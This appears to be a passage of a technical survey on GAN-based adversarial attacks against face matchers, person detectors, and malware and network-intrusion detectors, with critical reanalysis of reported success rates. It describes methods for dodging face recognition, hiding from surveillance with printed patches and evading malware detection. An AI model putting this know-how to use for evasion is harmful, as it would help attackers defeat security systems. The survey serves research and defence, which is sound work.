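AdvFaces is designed much like AdvGAN, but with a frozen face matcher in place of the target classifier. Deb and colleagues trained the generator against the matcher FaceNet and tested it on four others, including two unnamed commercial products. They set each matcher's threshold to give a false-match rate of 0.1% and used photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of faces from the web. The table compares the success rates of AdvFaces with those of a version of PGD that also used FaceNet.

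| Matcher | Dodging, AdvFaces | Dodging, PGD | Impersonation, AdvFaces | Impersonation, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (used in training) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 20.9% | 76.8% |
| SphereFace | 97.2% | 99.3% | 20.2% | 9.0% |
| ArcFace | 64.5% | 33.3% | 24.3% | 19.5% |
| Commercial product A | 83.0% | 18.7% | 20.8% | 1.8% |
| Commercial product B | 60.7% | 1.5% | 19.9% | 12.5% |

Dodging is easier than impersonation because the attacker only has to move the embedding away from one person, in almost any direction, whereas an impersonator has to reach a particular small region.

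AdvFaces' lead over PGD in dodging is less secure than it looks, because the PGD program was built for impersonation. Deb and colleagues made it dodge by aiming at a random other person, which is harder than moving away from the attacker. PGD's images were also badly damaged, with a structural similarity to the originals of 0.29, compared with 0.95 for AdvFaces (1 means identical).

AdvFaces impersonates about equally well on all five matchers, including the one it trained against. Adversarial examples usually work much better on the model used to make them, as PGD's do here. AdvFaces may be an exception because its generator added some of the target's real facial features, which any matcher would respond to. Deb and colleagues allowed larger changes for impersonation than for dodging, and they acknowledge that the impersonation images may contain features of both people. Some of the successes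 may therefore be blended faces that people would also find ambiguous.

The dodging rates are averages over 484,514 comparisons, most of which must come from a few people with very many photographs. The test set has 9,614 photographs of 1,680 people, or fewer than six each on average. If everyone had the same number, comparing each photograph with the others of the same person would give only about 45,000 comparisons, whereas one person with 500 photographs adds almost 250,000. The rates could be quite different if each person counted equally.

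### Makeup as a disguise for the perturbation

Makeup can make an attacker's visible changes to a face look ordinary. *Protecting Facial Privacy* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces AMT-GAN, a system designed to protect photographs that people post online. AMT-GAN copies the makeup from a reference photograph and hides the attack in that makeup. Its generator learns from two discriminators, one for faces with makeup and one for faces without, and from the similarity scores of several surrogate matchers.

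Makeup-transfer networks normally learn to preserve a face by applying new makeup, restoring the original style and comparing the result with the original photograph. With AMT-GAN, the adversarial changes disrupted the restoration step, because the generator had to use its own misleading output as input. Hu, Liu and colleagues added another network that removes these changes before that step. This improved the Fréchet inception distance (an automatic measure of realism, where lower is better) from 37.5 to 34.4.

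They tested impersonation on four matchers, each time using the other three as surrogates, with a threshold meant to give a false-match rate of 1%. The test photographs were 1,000 from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, and 332 from LADN, a makeup dataset. Averaging their results over the four matchers gives:

| Method | CelebA-HQ | LADN |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| Adv-Makeup (makeup generator) | 13.7% | 15.8% |
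| PGD | 25.8% | 26.1% |
| TI-DIM (per-image transfer attack) | 43.1% | 40.2% |
| TIP-IM (per-image privacy attack) | 45.3% | 54.9% |
| AMT-GAN (makeup generator) | 44.9% | 60.8% |

AMT-GAN is about level with the best per-image attack on one dataset and six points ahead on the other. Adv-Makeup, an earlier generator that changes only the area around the eyes, does much worse, though these measurements come from a competing paper. Adv-Makeup's smaller changes kept the photographs closer to the originals.

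The first row should be near 1%, but on one matcher 12.7% of unaltered CelebA-HQ photographs already matched the target. There were only a few targets, so one whose face tends to score highly against strangers could explain this. If all the photographs that already matched still matched after the attack, excluding them lowers AMT-GAN's success rate on that matcher from 50.7% to about 44%.

These rates measure how often a photograph matches somebody else. For privacy, it matters more whether the photograph still matches the person in it, and Hu, Liu and colleagues don't report that.

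AMT-GAN and other attacks were also tested on two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun, which return a confidence that two photographs show the same person. AMT-GAN's average confidence was 64.6 on Face++, compared with 62.0 for the next best attack, and 53.5 on Aliyun, compared with 32.4. The paper's abstract calls this a higher success rate, but an average confidence doesn't show how many images would have passed a threshold.

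AMT-GAN changes a typical pixel value by about 27 levels out of 255, compared with about 6 for TIP-IM. Most of this change comes from the makeup, since an ordinary, non-adversarial makeup-transfer network changes values by about 32 levels. AMT-GAN's generator works better on photographs of women because its training set contains more of them. *PrivacyGAN* (2023), which presents a rival method, says that some people wouldn't want to publish photographs of themselves in makeup, and that AMT-GAN may fail if the face is unclear.

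All these results come from image files, but *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) tested real makeup on people. A makeup artist copied a digital design onto each participant's face, and a camera filmed the result. The system identified participants in 47.6% of frames without makeup, 33.7% with random makeup and 1.2% with the designed makeup. The comparison with random makeup separates the effect of the design from that of makeup in general. However, the system missed bare faces in more than half of the frames, so it was already fairly easy to dodge.

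### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, trained what they call an adversarial generative net (AGN) to design patterns for eyeglass frames. The generator turns random numbers into a pattern for frames of a fixed shape, and the discriminator compares the pattern with about 16,700 images made from real designs. The attack has no perturbation budget, so the pattern can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but it must fit within the frames and look like something a person might buy.

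The attack targeted four white-box classifiers built from two face recognition networks. Each network had one version that recognised 10 people and another that recognised 143. Because each classifier had a fixed set of labels, the fooling loss could use the label probabilities, as in an ordinary attack on a classifier.

On image files, every dodging attempt succeeded, and impersonation succeeded 88% to 100% of the time. Sharif and colleagues also trained the generator to evade a detector of adversarial examples that had made no mistakes in its own tests. Dodging still succeeded every time, and impersonation succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. The detector failed against an adaptive attack, as Defense-GAN had.

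Three of the researchers then wore printed frames and moved their heads in front of a camera. Each tried dodging and impersonation against all four classifiers, and each attempt produced about 75 video frames. In a separate test they stood still while the light varied. The table gives the average share of video frames in which the classifier misidentified the wearer (for dodging) or identified the wearer as the target (for impersonation).

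| Test with printed frames | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Moving head, earlier per-image attack | 67% | 31% |
| Moving head, AGN | 97% | 68% |
| Moving head, AGN, confident matches only | Not applicable | 37% |
| Varied light, AGN | 96% | 61% |

In the third row, a video frame counts as a success only if the target's probability passed a threshold that Sharif and colleagues had chosen to avoid false matches. This requirement nearly halves the success rate, and in four of the 12 impersonations no frame met it. A classifier with a fixed set of labels is therefore much harder to fool when its operator also requires a minimum confidence.

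The 68% is also an average over selected targets. When an impersonation failed, usually because the printer couldn't reproduce the design, the researchers picked another target at random. They tried 22 targets to get the 12 results, and in one of those 12 the face recognition system identified the attacker as the target in only 3% of video frames. An attacker who needs to pass as one particular person would probably do worse than this average.

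One design could work for several people. In digital tests, after training on 100 people, the generator produced sets of ten designs that let 92% to 94% of the remaining people dodge the larger classifiers. A person counted as successful if at least one of the ten designs worked, and the researchers selected the ten by their results on the test images.

The attacks were less successful when transferred between models. Video frames that fooled the VGG classifiers also fooled the matching OpenFace classifiers 44% to 52% of the time, but only 20% to 28% transferred the other way. The OpenFace classifiers were fragile even without an attack, since ordinary generated eyeglasses were enough to dodge the larger one 22% of the time.

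To test whether the designs looked suspicious, Sharif and colleagues asked 301 people to label patterns as real or computer-generated. Participants labelled 61% of the real patterns as real, compared with 47% of the AGN patterns and about a third of those from the earlier attack. The discriminator seems to have made the patterns more convincing, though people could still tell the difference on average. Participants saw flat pictures of frames, so the study doesn't show how a guard would react to someone wearing them.

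### Angle, light and colour

An attacker who edits an image file controls every pixel value, but a printed pattern reaches the classifier only after a printer has changed its colours and a camera has recorded it at some angle, distance and brightness. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel values can stop working after any of these changes.

Training can prepare for this by averaging the fooling loss over many simulated conditions. If $p$ is the pattern, $t$ is a random change of angle, light or colour, and $x \oplus t(p)$ is a photograph with the changed pattern laid over the face, the attack minimises

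$$\mathbb{E}_{x, t}\left[L_{\text{adv}}(x \oplus t(p))\right]$$

As an illustration, suppose that two patterns give the following similarity scores in a dodging attack, where a score below 0.28 is a success:

| Light | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Dim | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Normal | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Bright | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Training only in normal light would select pattern A, which fails in the other two conditions. Training on the average over all three conditions selects pattern B, which works in each of them.

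Sharif and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. When they left the model of lighting out of training, one wearer's average dodging rate under varied light fell from 88% to 40%. The difference is not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.06$), which is unsurprising with one wearer and four classifiers.

Simulations cover only some of the conditions in which a camera is used. Wearers in the main test stood at a fixed distance indoors, kept a neutral expression and turned their heads by modest angles. Turning or tilting the head by 10 degrees roughly halved the odds of success against the VGG classifiers, but tilting it up or down raised the odds of success against the OpenFace classifiers. An attacker therefore couldn't assume that head pose affects every system the same way.

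### Liveness checks and current systems

A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, usually to reject printed photographs, replayed videos and masks. Deb and colleagues treat these as a separate kind of attack from altered image files. Their tests of AdvFaces used no camera or liveness check, and neither did the tests of AMT-GAN. The eyeglass experiments used a camera, but the video frames went straight to the classifiers. These success rates therefore do not measure the chance of getting past a complete system.

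The targets are also old. The public matchers in the AdvFaces test date from 2015 to 2019, and the commercial services were tested in 2022 or earlier. Those services may have changed their matchers or thresholds since, which would change the rates. A tester in 2026 needs new measurements on the current system, using that system's own threshold and with any liveness check switched on.

### Natural-looking patches against object detectors

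Printed attacks can also hide people from object detectors, networks that draw boxes round the things in a picture and label them. The attacker makes a patch, often for a T-shirt, that causes the detector to miss the wearer. Patches designed without limits on their appearance tend to be garish. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* by searching the latent space of a GAN trained on photographs, so that every candidate patch looked like a photograph, for example of a dog.

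For each box, the detector estimates the probability that it contains an object and the probability that the object is a person. The search lowers the product of the two for the highest-scoring box, and reducing either one enough will hide the person from the detector. Limiting the size of the latent numbers keeps the patch realistic, while loosening that limit makes it more effective but less realistic.

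The table gives average precision on INRIA, a set of street photographs with people. The detector's results without a patch count as 100%, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Detector | Plain grey patch | Natural patch made for this detector | Unconstrained patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7% | 12.1% | 2.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2% | 34.9% | 22.5% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.5% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
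| YOLOv4 | 66.5% | 22.6% | 12.9% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5% | 42.5% | 39.4% |

The natural patches are much stronger than a grey square, but the unconstrained patch beats them by 1 to 12 points. This gap understates how much effectiveness is lost by making a patch look natural, because each natural patch was made for the detector it was tested on, while the same unconstrained patch was used on every detector. When the natural patch made for YOLOv2 was tested on YOLOv4, the detector's precision was 50.6%, compared with 12.9% for the unconstrained patch.

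However, people found these patches more natural-looking than earlier ones. In a survey of 24 people, 67% judged one of the patches natural and 75% judged another natural, compared with 8% and 50% for two earlier patches. In a second survey, one of the newer patches scored 62.5% and a real photograph scored 100%.

Hu, Kung and colleagues also filmed one person in a T-shirt printed with an adversarial patch beside another in an ordinary shirt. The detector always found the person in the ordinary shirt. It found the wearer of the patch in 24% to 38% of cases indoors and in 43% to 44% outdoors. The test used a single patch against the detector it was made for, with the wearer about two metres from the camera. A surveillance system that needs to detect someone only occasionally in a video would still have found the wearer in every setting.

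Averaging over simulated conditions helped less here than with the eyeglass frames. Training with rotated patches made the attack more effective when patches were rotated, lowering precision from 13.4% to 10.2%. But when the test combined every simulated change, including creases, blur and partial covering, precision was 60.4% even after training on all of them, close to the 64.7% for a plain grey patch in the easier test. Hu, Kung and colleagues suspect that the GAN's latent space is too limited to contain a picture that works under all these conditions.

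Natural-looking patches may not always be weaker than unconstrained ones. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes TnT, which attacks image classifiers with patches from a GAN trained on flowers. TnT had up to three times the success rate of LaVAN, an earlier patch attack, though a stronger unconstrained attack might have outperformed TnT.

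Diffusion models have begun to replace GANs here, as they have in latent searches for whole images. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, argue that earlier methods need a lot of tuning to produce patches that are both inconspicuous and effective, and use a diffusion model instead. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) reports patches that look more natural than those of similar methods, but claims only "competitive attack performance", not stronger attacks, on files and printed objects. Both papers test attacks on object detectors, so they don't show whether diffusion models would improve attacks on face matchers.

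## Malware and network traffic detectors

An attacker has less freedom to change programs and network traffic than photographs or printed patterns. Most machine-learning malware detectors work from a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes a program. The list might have a 1 for each system function the program calls and a 0 for each one it doesn't. A network intrusion detector uses a similar list for each connection, with entries such as duration, protocol and number of bytes.

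Many of these features are discrete. A pixel value can change by 8/255, but a yes-or-no feature can only flip, so its L-infinity change is always 0 or 1. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) therefore counts the changed features instead. Attacks designed for images do not enforce this restriction. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) points out that FGSM gives yes-or-no traffic features values other than 0 and 1.

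Features also depend on each other. If a connection carried 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, the average packet had 500 bytes. If a generator changes only the packet count, to 20, each value in the record is still plausible but the combination is impossible.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) note in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* that a small perturbation budget doesn't solve these problems, because nobody judges a traffic record by eye. The altered program or traffic has to keep working, and changing one feature can break a program that would still run after changes to fifty others.

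### MalGAN

Hu and Tan's MalGAN, the 2017 attack whose generator may only add features, describes each program by a vector of 160 yes-or-no values, one for each of 160 system functions. The generator receives this vector and ten random numbers, and outputs a value between 0 and 1 for every feature. Values above 0.5 add the feature. An invented example with five features shows the arithmetic:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
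|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generator's output | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Vector used to train the generator | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Final vector | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Rounding to 0 or 1 would block the gradient, so the generator trains on the unrounded values in the third row. It gets no gradient for features 1 and 4 because the program already has them.

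The gradients come from the substitute detector, which learns from the hidden detector's classifications much as in dynamic distillation. The generator's loss falls as the substitute becomes less confident that the altered vectors are malware, and it doesn't penalise the number of added features. Adding features can hide malware only if the hidden detector treats some of them as evidence that a program is harmless.

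Hu and Tan tested MalGAN on 180,000 programs from a program-sharing website, about 30% of them malware. In one test, the attacker and the detector trained on the same programs, and in the other, each trained on a separate 40% of the collection. The table gives the share of malware detected among programs that neither had trained on.

| Detector | Shared training set, before | Shared, after | Separate training sets, before | Separate, after |
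|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.4% | 0.2% | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| Logistic regression | 92.3% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 94.0% | 0.2% | 92.0% | 2.1% |
| Support vector machine | 93.1% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| Neural network | 94.9% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Vote of all five | 95.6% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |

The attacker doesn't know which type of detector it faces, but it knows all 160 features. Even the separate training sets come from the same website, so they resemble each other more than an attacker's collection might resemble an antivirus company's.

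The attack also needs the detector to classify many examples. The attacker's 40% of the data contains about 21,600 malicious programs, and training ran for up to 100 passes. If each pass used all of them, the detector would have to classify about two million altered vectors. MalGAN doesn't produce files, but a real antivirus product accepts only files, so the attacker would have to make one for each query.

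Hu and Tan also tried a gradient attack on a substitute for the random forest. The forest still detected 91.0% of the altered test malware, or 90.1% when they kept retraining the substitute on altered examples. They say MalGAN did better because its generator can learn more complex changes.

They then retrained the random forest on MalGAN's outputs, after which it detected all of them. After one more pass of training, MalGAN evaded it completely again, and ten repetitions of this cycle gave the same result. Hu and Tan conclude that such detectors can hardly work against an attacker who keeps retraining. But they don't report how often the detectors flagged benign programs as malware, before or after retraining, so it's unclear whether the retrained versions would have been usable.

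### IDSGAN

Lin, Shi and Xue (2018) applied a similar design to network traffic in *IDSGAN*. They used NSL-KDD, a benchmark that describes each connection by 41 features and labels it as normal or as a type of attack. For each type of attack, they fixed the groups of features they considered essential to it and let the generator change the rest. IDSGAN's discriminator, like MalGAN's substitute, learns to copy the hidden detector.

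The seven detectors trained on half of the benchmark's training records, and the attacker used the other half. The table shows how many denial-of-service records each detector caught in the separate test set. These records come from attempts to overwhelm a service. For the last column, Lin and colleagues kept another 12 features fixed, so the generator could change 11 instead of 23.

| Detector | No attack | 23 features free | 11 features free |
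|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 82.4% | 0.04% | 25.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Neural network | 82.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.9% | 1.2% | 34.0% |
| Decision tree | 75.1% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Random forest | 73.3% | 1.3% | 26.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.2% | 0.9% | 71.0% |

The main result, detection rates near zero, therefore depends heavily on which features an attacker can change in practice. The choice in the middle column is doubtful. It holds constant the features that describe connections in the past two seconds but lets the attacker change those that describe the past 100 connections, although much of the same traffic can determine both.

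IDSGAN also reduced detection to below 1% for two rarer types of attack, in which an intruder gains access to a machine or extra privileges on it. This is weak evidence because the detectors caught only 0.6% to 12.7% of those records to begin with. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the method on raw traffic.

### A vector is not a working file

MalGAN and IDSGAN both stop at an altered feature vector. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains the vectors, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. If $\varphi$ is the program that extracts the features from an object $z$, the classifier sees $x = \varphi(z)$. A feature-space attack looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the classifier mislabel $x + \delta$. A problem-space attack has to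 change the object itself into $T(z)$, and the classifier then sees

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\eta$ stands for side-effect features, the further changes needed to keep the object valid.

Suppose a detector flags programs with a score above 0, and a malicious program scores 2. In feature space, adding one feature with a weight of −3 lowers the score to −1 and hides the program. But if no working program can have that feature without two others, each with a weight of +0.8, the real score is 0.6 and the detector still flags the program. Such side effects can also help the attacker, and they are usually impossible to calculate in advance.

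Working back from a feature vector to an object is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. It has no general solution for software, because different programs can have the same vector and some vectors match no program. Gradients also can't pass through the feature extraction. The problem hardly arises with images, because the attacker can set each pixel directly.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack requires a successful feature-space attack. A successful feature-space attack is sufficient if the attacker can also turn every permitted change to the feature vector into a valid change to the object. MalGAN's results meet the first condition, but Hu and Tan didn't test whether every permitted change to the vector could be turned into a valid change to the malware.

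A problem-space attack also has to meet four requirements:

- The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically.
- The object must keep its original behaviour.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive any processing before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

MalGAN's add-only rule is a reasonable argument that the behaviour would survive, but Hu and Tan built and ran no altered programs to check.

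How much this matters depends on the features. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) tests MalGAN on detectors of malicious PDF files. It notes that the altered examples aren't actual PDFs, but still treats the attack as realisable because an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a file. This is plausible for detectors that use only a PDF's structure, but less so for detectors whose features have many dependencies.

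GANs can also work directly on a file's bytes. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) describes GAPGAN, which added bytes equal to 2.5% of the file's length and had a 100% success rate against MalConv, a detector that reads bytes. Preprocessing may remove such additions. Pierazzi and colleagues note that removing redundant bytes could defeat an earlier attack of this kind.

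Attacks on real programs can succeed. Pierazzi and colleagues modified Android malware, without using a GAN, to evade DREBIN, a detector they had trained on part of a collection of about 170,000 apps. They report producing an evasive version of all the malware in their experiments, usually within minutes. The attack assumed full knowledge of the detector, and the success rates leave out apps on which their editing software failed. They installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, which shows that the apps ran but not that every function still worked.

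### Reruns of MalGAN

Podschwadt and Takabi tested MalGAN and several gradient attacks on two sets of Android apps. One was Drebin, from which they kept 500 features, and the other had only 398 apps and 330 features.

| | Drebin | Small set |
|---|---|---|
| Malware missed without an attack | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Missed after MalGAN | 0.0% | 77.1% |
| Missed after the best gradient attack | 32.8% | 100% |
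| Average features changed by MalGAN | 227 | 164 |

On Drebin, MalGAN made malware easier to detect, possibly because an app with more than 200 extra features no longer resembles an ordinary benign app. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest penalising large changes or using a more complex generator.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to MalGAN, because the gradient attacks had full access to the target, whereas Podschwadt and Takabi seem to have trained MalGAN against a smaller network and relied on its examples transferring to the target. The small dataset's test portion also had only about 50 malicious apps. Still, the rerun shows that near-zero detection doesn't automatically carry over to other data and detectors.

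Other researchers questioned how much MalGAN's attacker knows. In the original experiments, the attacker and the detector use the same list of system functions. In a 2019 version, Improved MalGAN, Kawai and colleagues gave them different lists and used a single malicious program instead of a large collection. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) notes that the original attack loads the detector into its own program, which a real attacker usually couldn't do, while the improved version receives only the detector's verdicts. This makes the attacker more realistic, but another survey, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), still classes both versions as feature-space attacks.

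### Traffic attacks with the rules enforced

Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, adapted AdvGAN to traffic. Their generator, NIDSGAN, may not change the features that define the attack or the protocol, and it must keep every other feature within the range observed for that type of attack. They then compared three generators on NSL-KDD, with the attacker training a copy of the hidden detector on about 60,000 records:

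| | AdvGAN | IDSGAN | NIDSGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without constraints | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success with all constraints | 0% | 19% | 96% |

With only 740 records, NIDSGAN's success rate under the constraints fell to 75%. The comparison favours NIDSGAN because its developers chose the constraints and trained it to satisfy them, but it still shows that nearly all of AdvGAN's and IDSGAN's apparent success came from records that violated those constraints.

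Zolbayar and colleagues also criticise IDSGAN's data split, because halving the detector's training data may weaken it and an attacker is unlikely to have 60,000 records from the benchmark that the detector trained on. Their own results varied widely by dataset. With just 140 records, NIDSGAN fooled three detectors 19% to 27% of the time on NSL-KDD, but 90% to 96% of the time on CICIDS-2017, a larger benchmark.

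NIDSGAN is also a feature-space attack. Keeping each value within its observed range doesn't rule out impossible combinations like the packet count above. Zolbayar and colleagues didn't send the altered traffic over a real network, which they left to future work.

Gradient attacks have the same weakness. Grini and colleagues ran seven standard attacks on an NSL-KDD detector and found that up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid. Removing these reduced the measured damage by 52% to nearly 100% for most attacks. Their published filter checks binary features and whether the protocol, service and flag are compatible. It doesn't check whether quantities such as bytes and duration are consistent, so the true share of invalid examples could be higher.

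Domain constraints stop attacks that ignore them much more reliably than attacks designed to obey them, so they don't necessarily make detectors safe. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) found that up to 82% of PGD's examples broke the rules of their domain, and that correcting those examples restored 34% of a model's accuracy in one case. But in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), an attack designed to obey the constraints succeeded every time for most of the inputs tested.

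### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Some recent GAN research still generates only feature vectors. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) represents each of its 20,000 programs by 160 features, the same number as MalGAN, but obtains them by running the programs in an isolated environment. Malware makes up 70% of its collection, compared with 30% of Hu and Tan's, so the two sets of detection results aren't directly comparable.

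Research on real files now often starts from the inverse-mapping problem. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors that monitor a program's behaviour, stresses that some points in feature space don't correspond to any executable program. *Phantomware* (2026) adds that, for a given malicious program and detector, there may be no working variant that evades detection. In that case no generator could succeed, so a 100% success rate on feature vectors might correspond to 0% on files.

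*REPLICANT* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to choose which changes to make to the program itself. In its black-box tests, the attacker sees only the target's labels and trains on a surrogate model built from data distinctly different from the target's. These conditions are stricter than MalGAN's, where the attacker shares the target's feature list and makes many queries.

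Researchers who still alter traffic features have become more careful about what they claim. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri et al., 2026) tests general-purpose models for tabular data on two intrusion benchmarks. It changes the features without enforcing the rules of network protocols, and describes the resulting errors as a weakness of the models, not as proof that an attacker could send such traffic.
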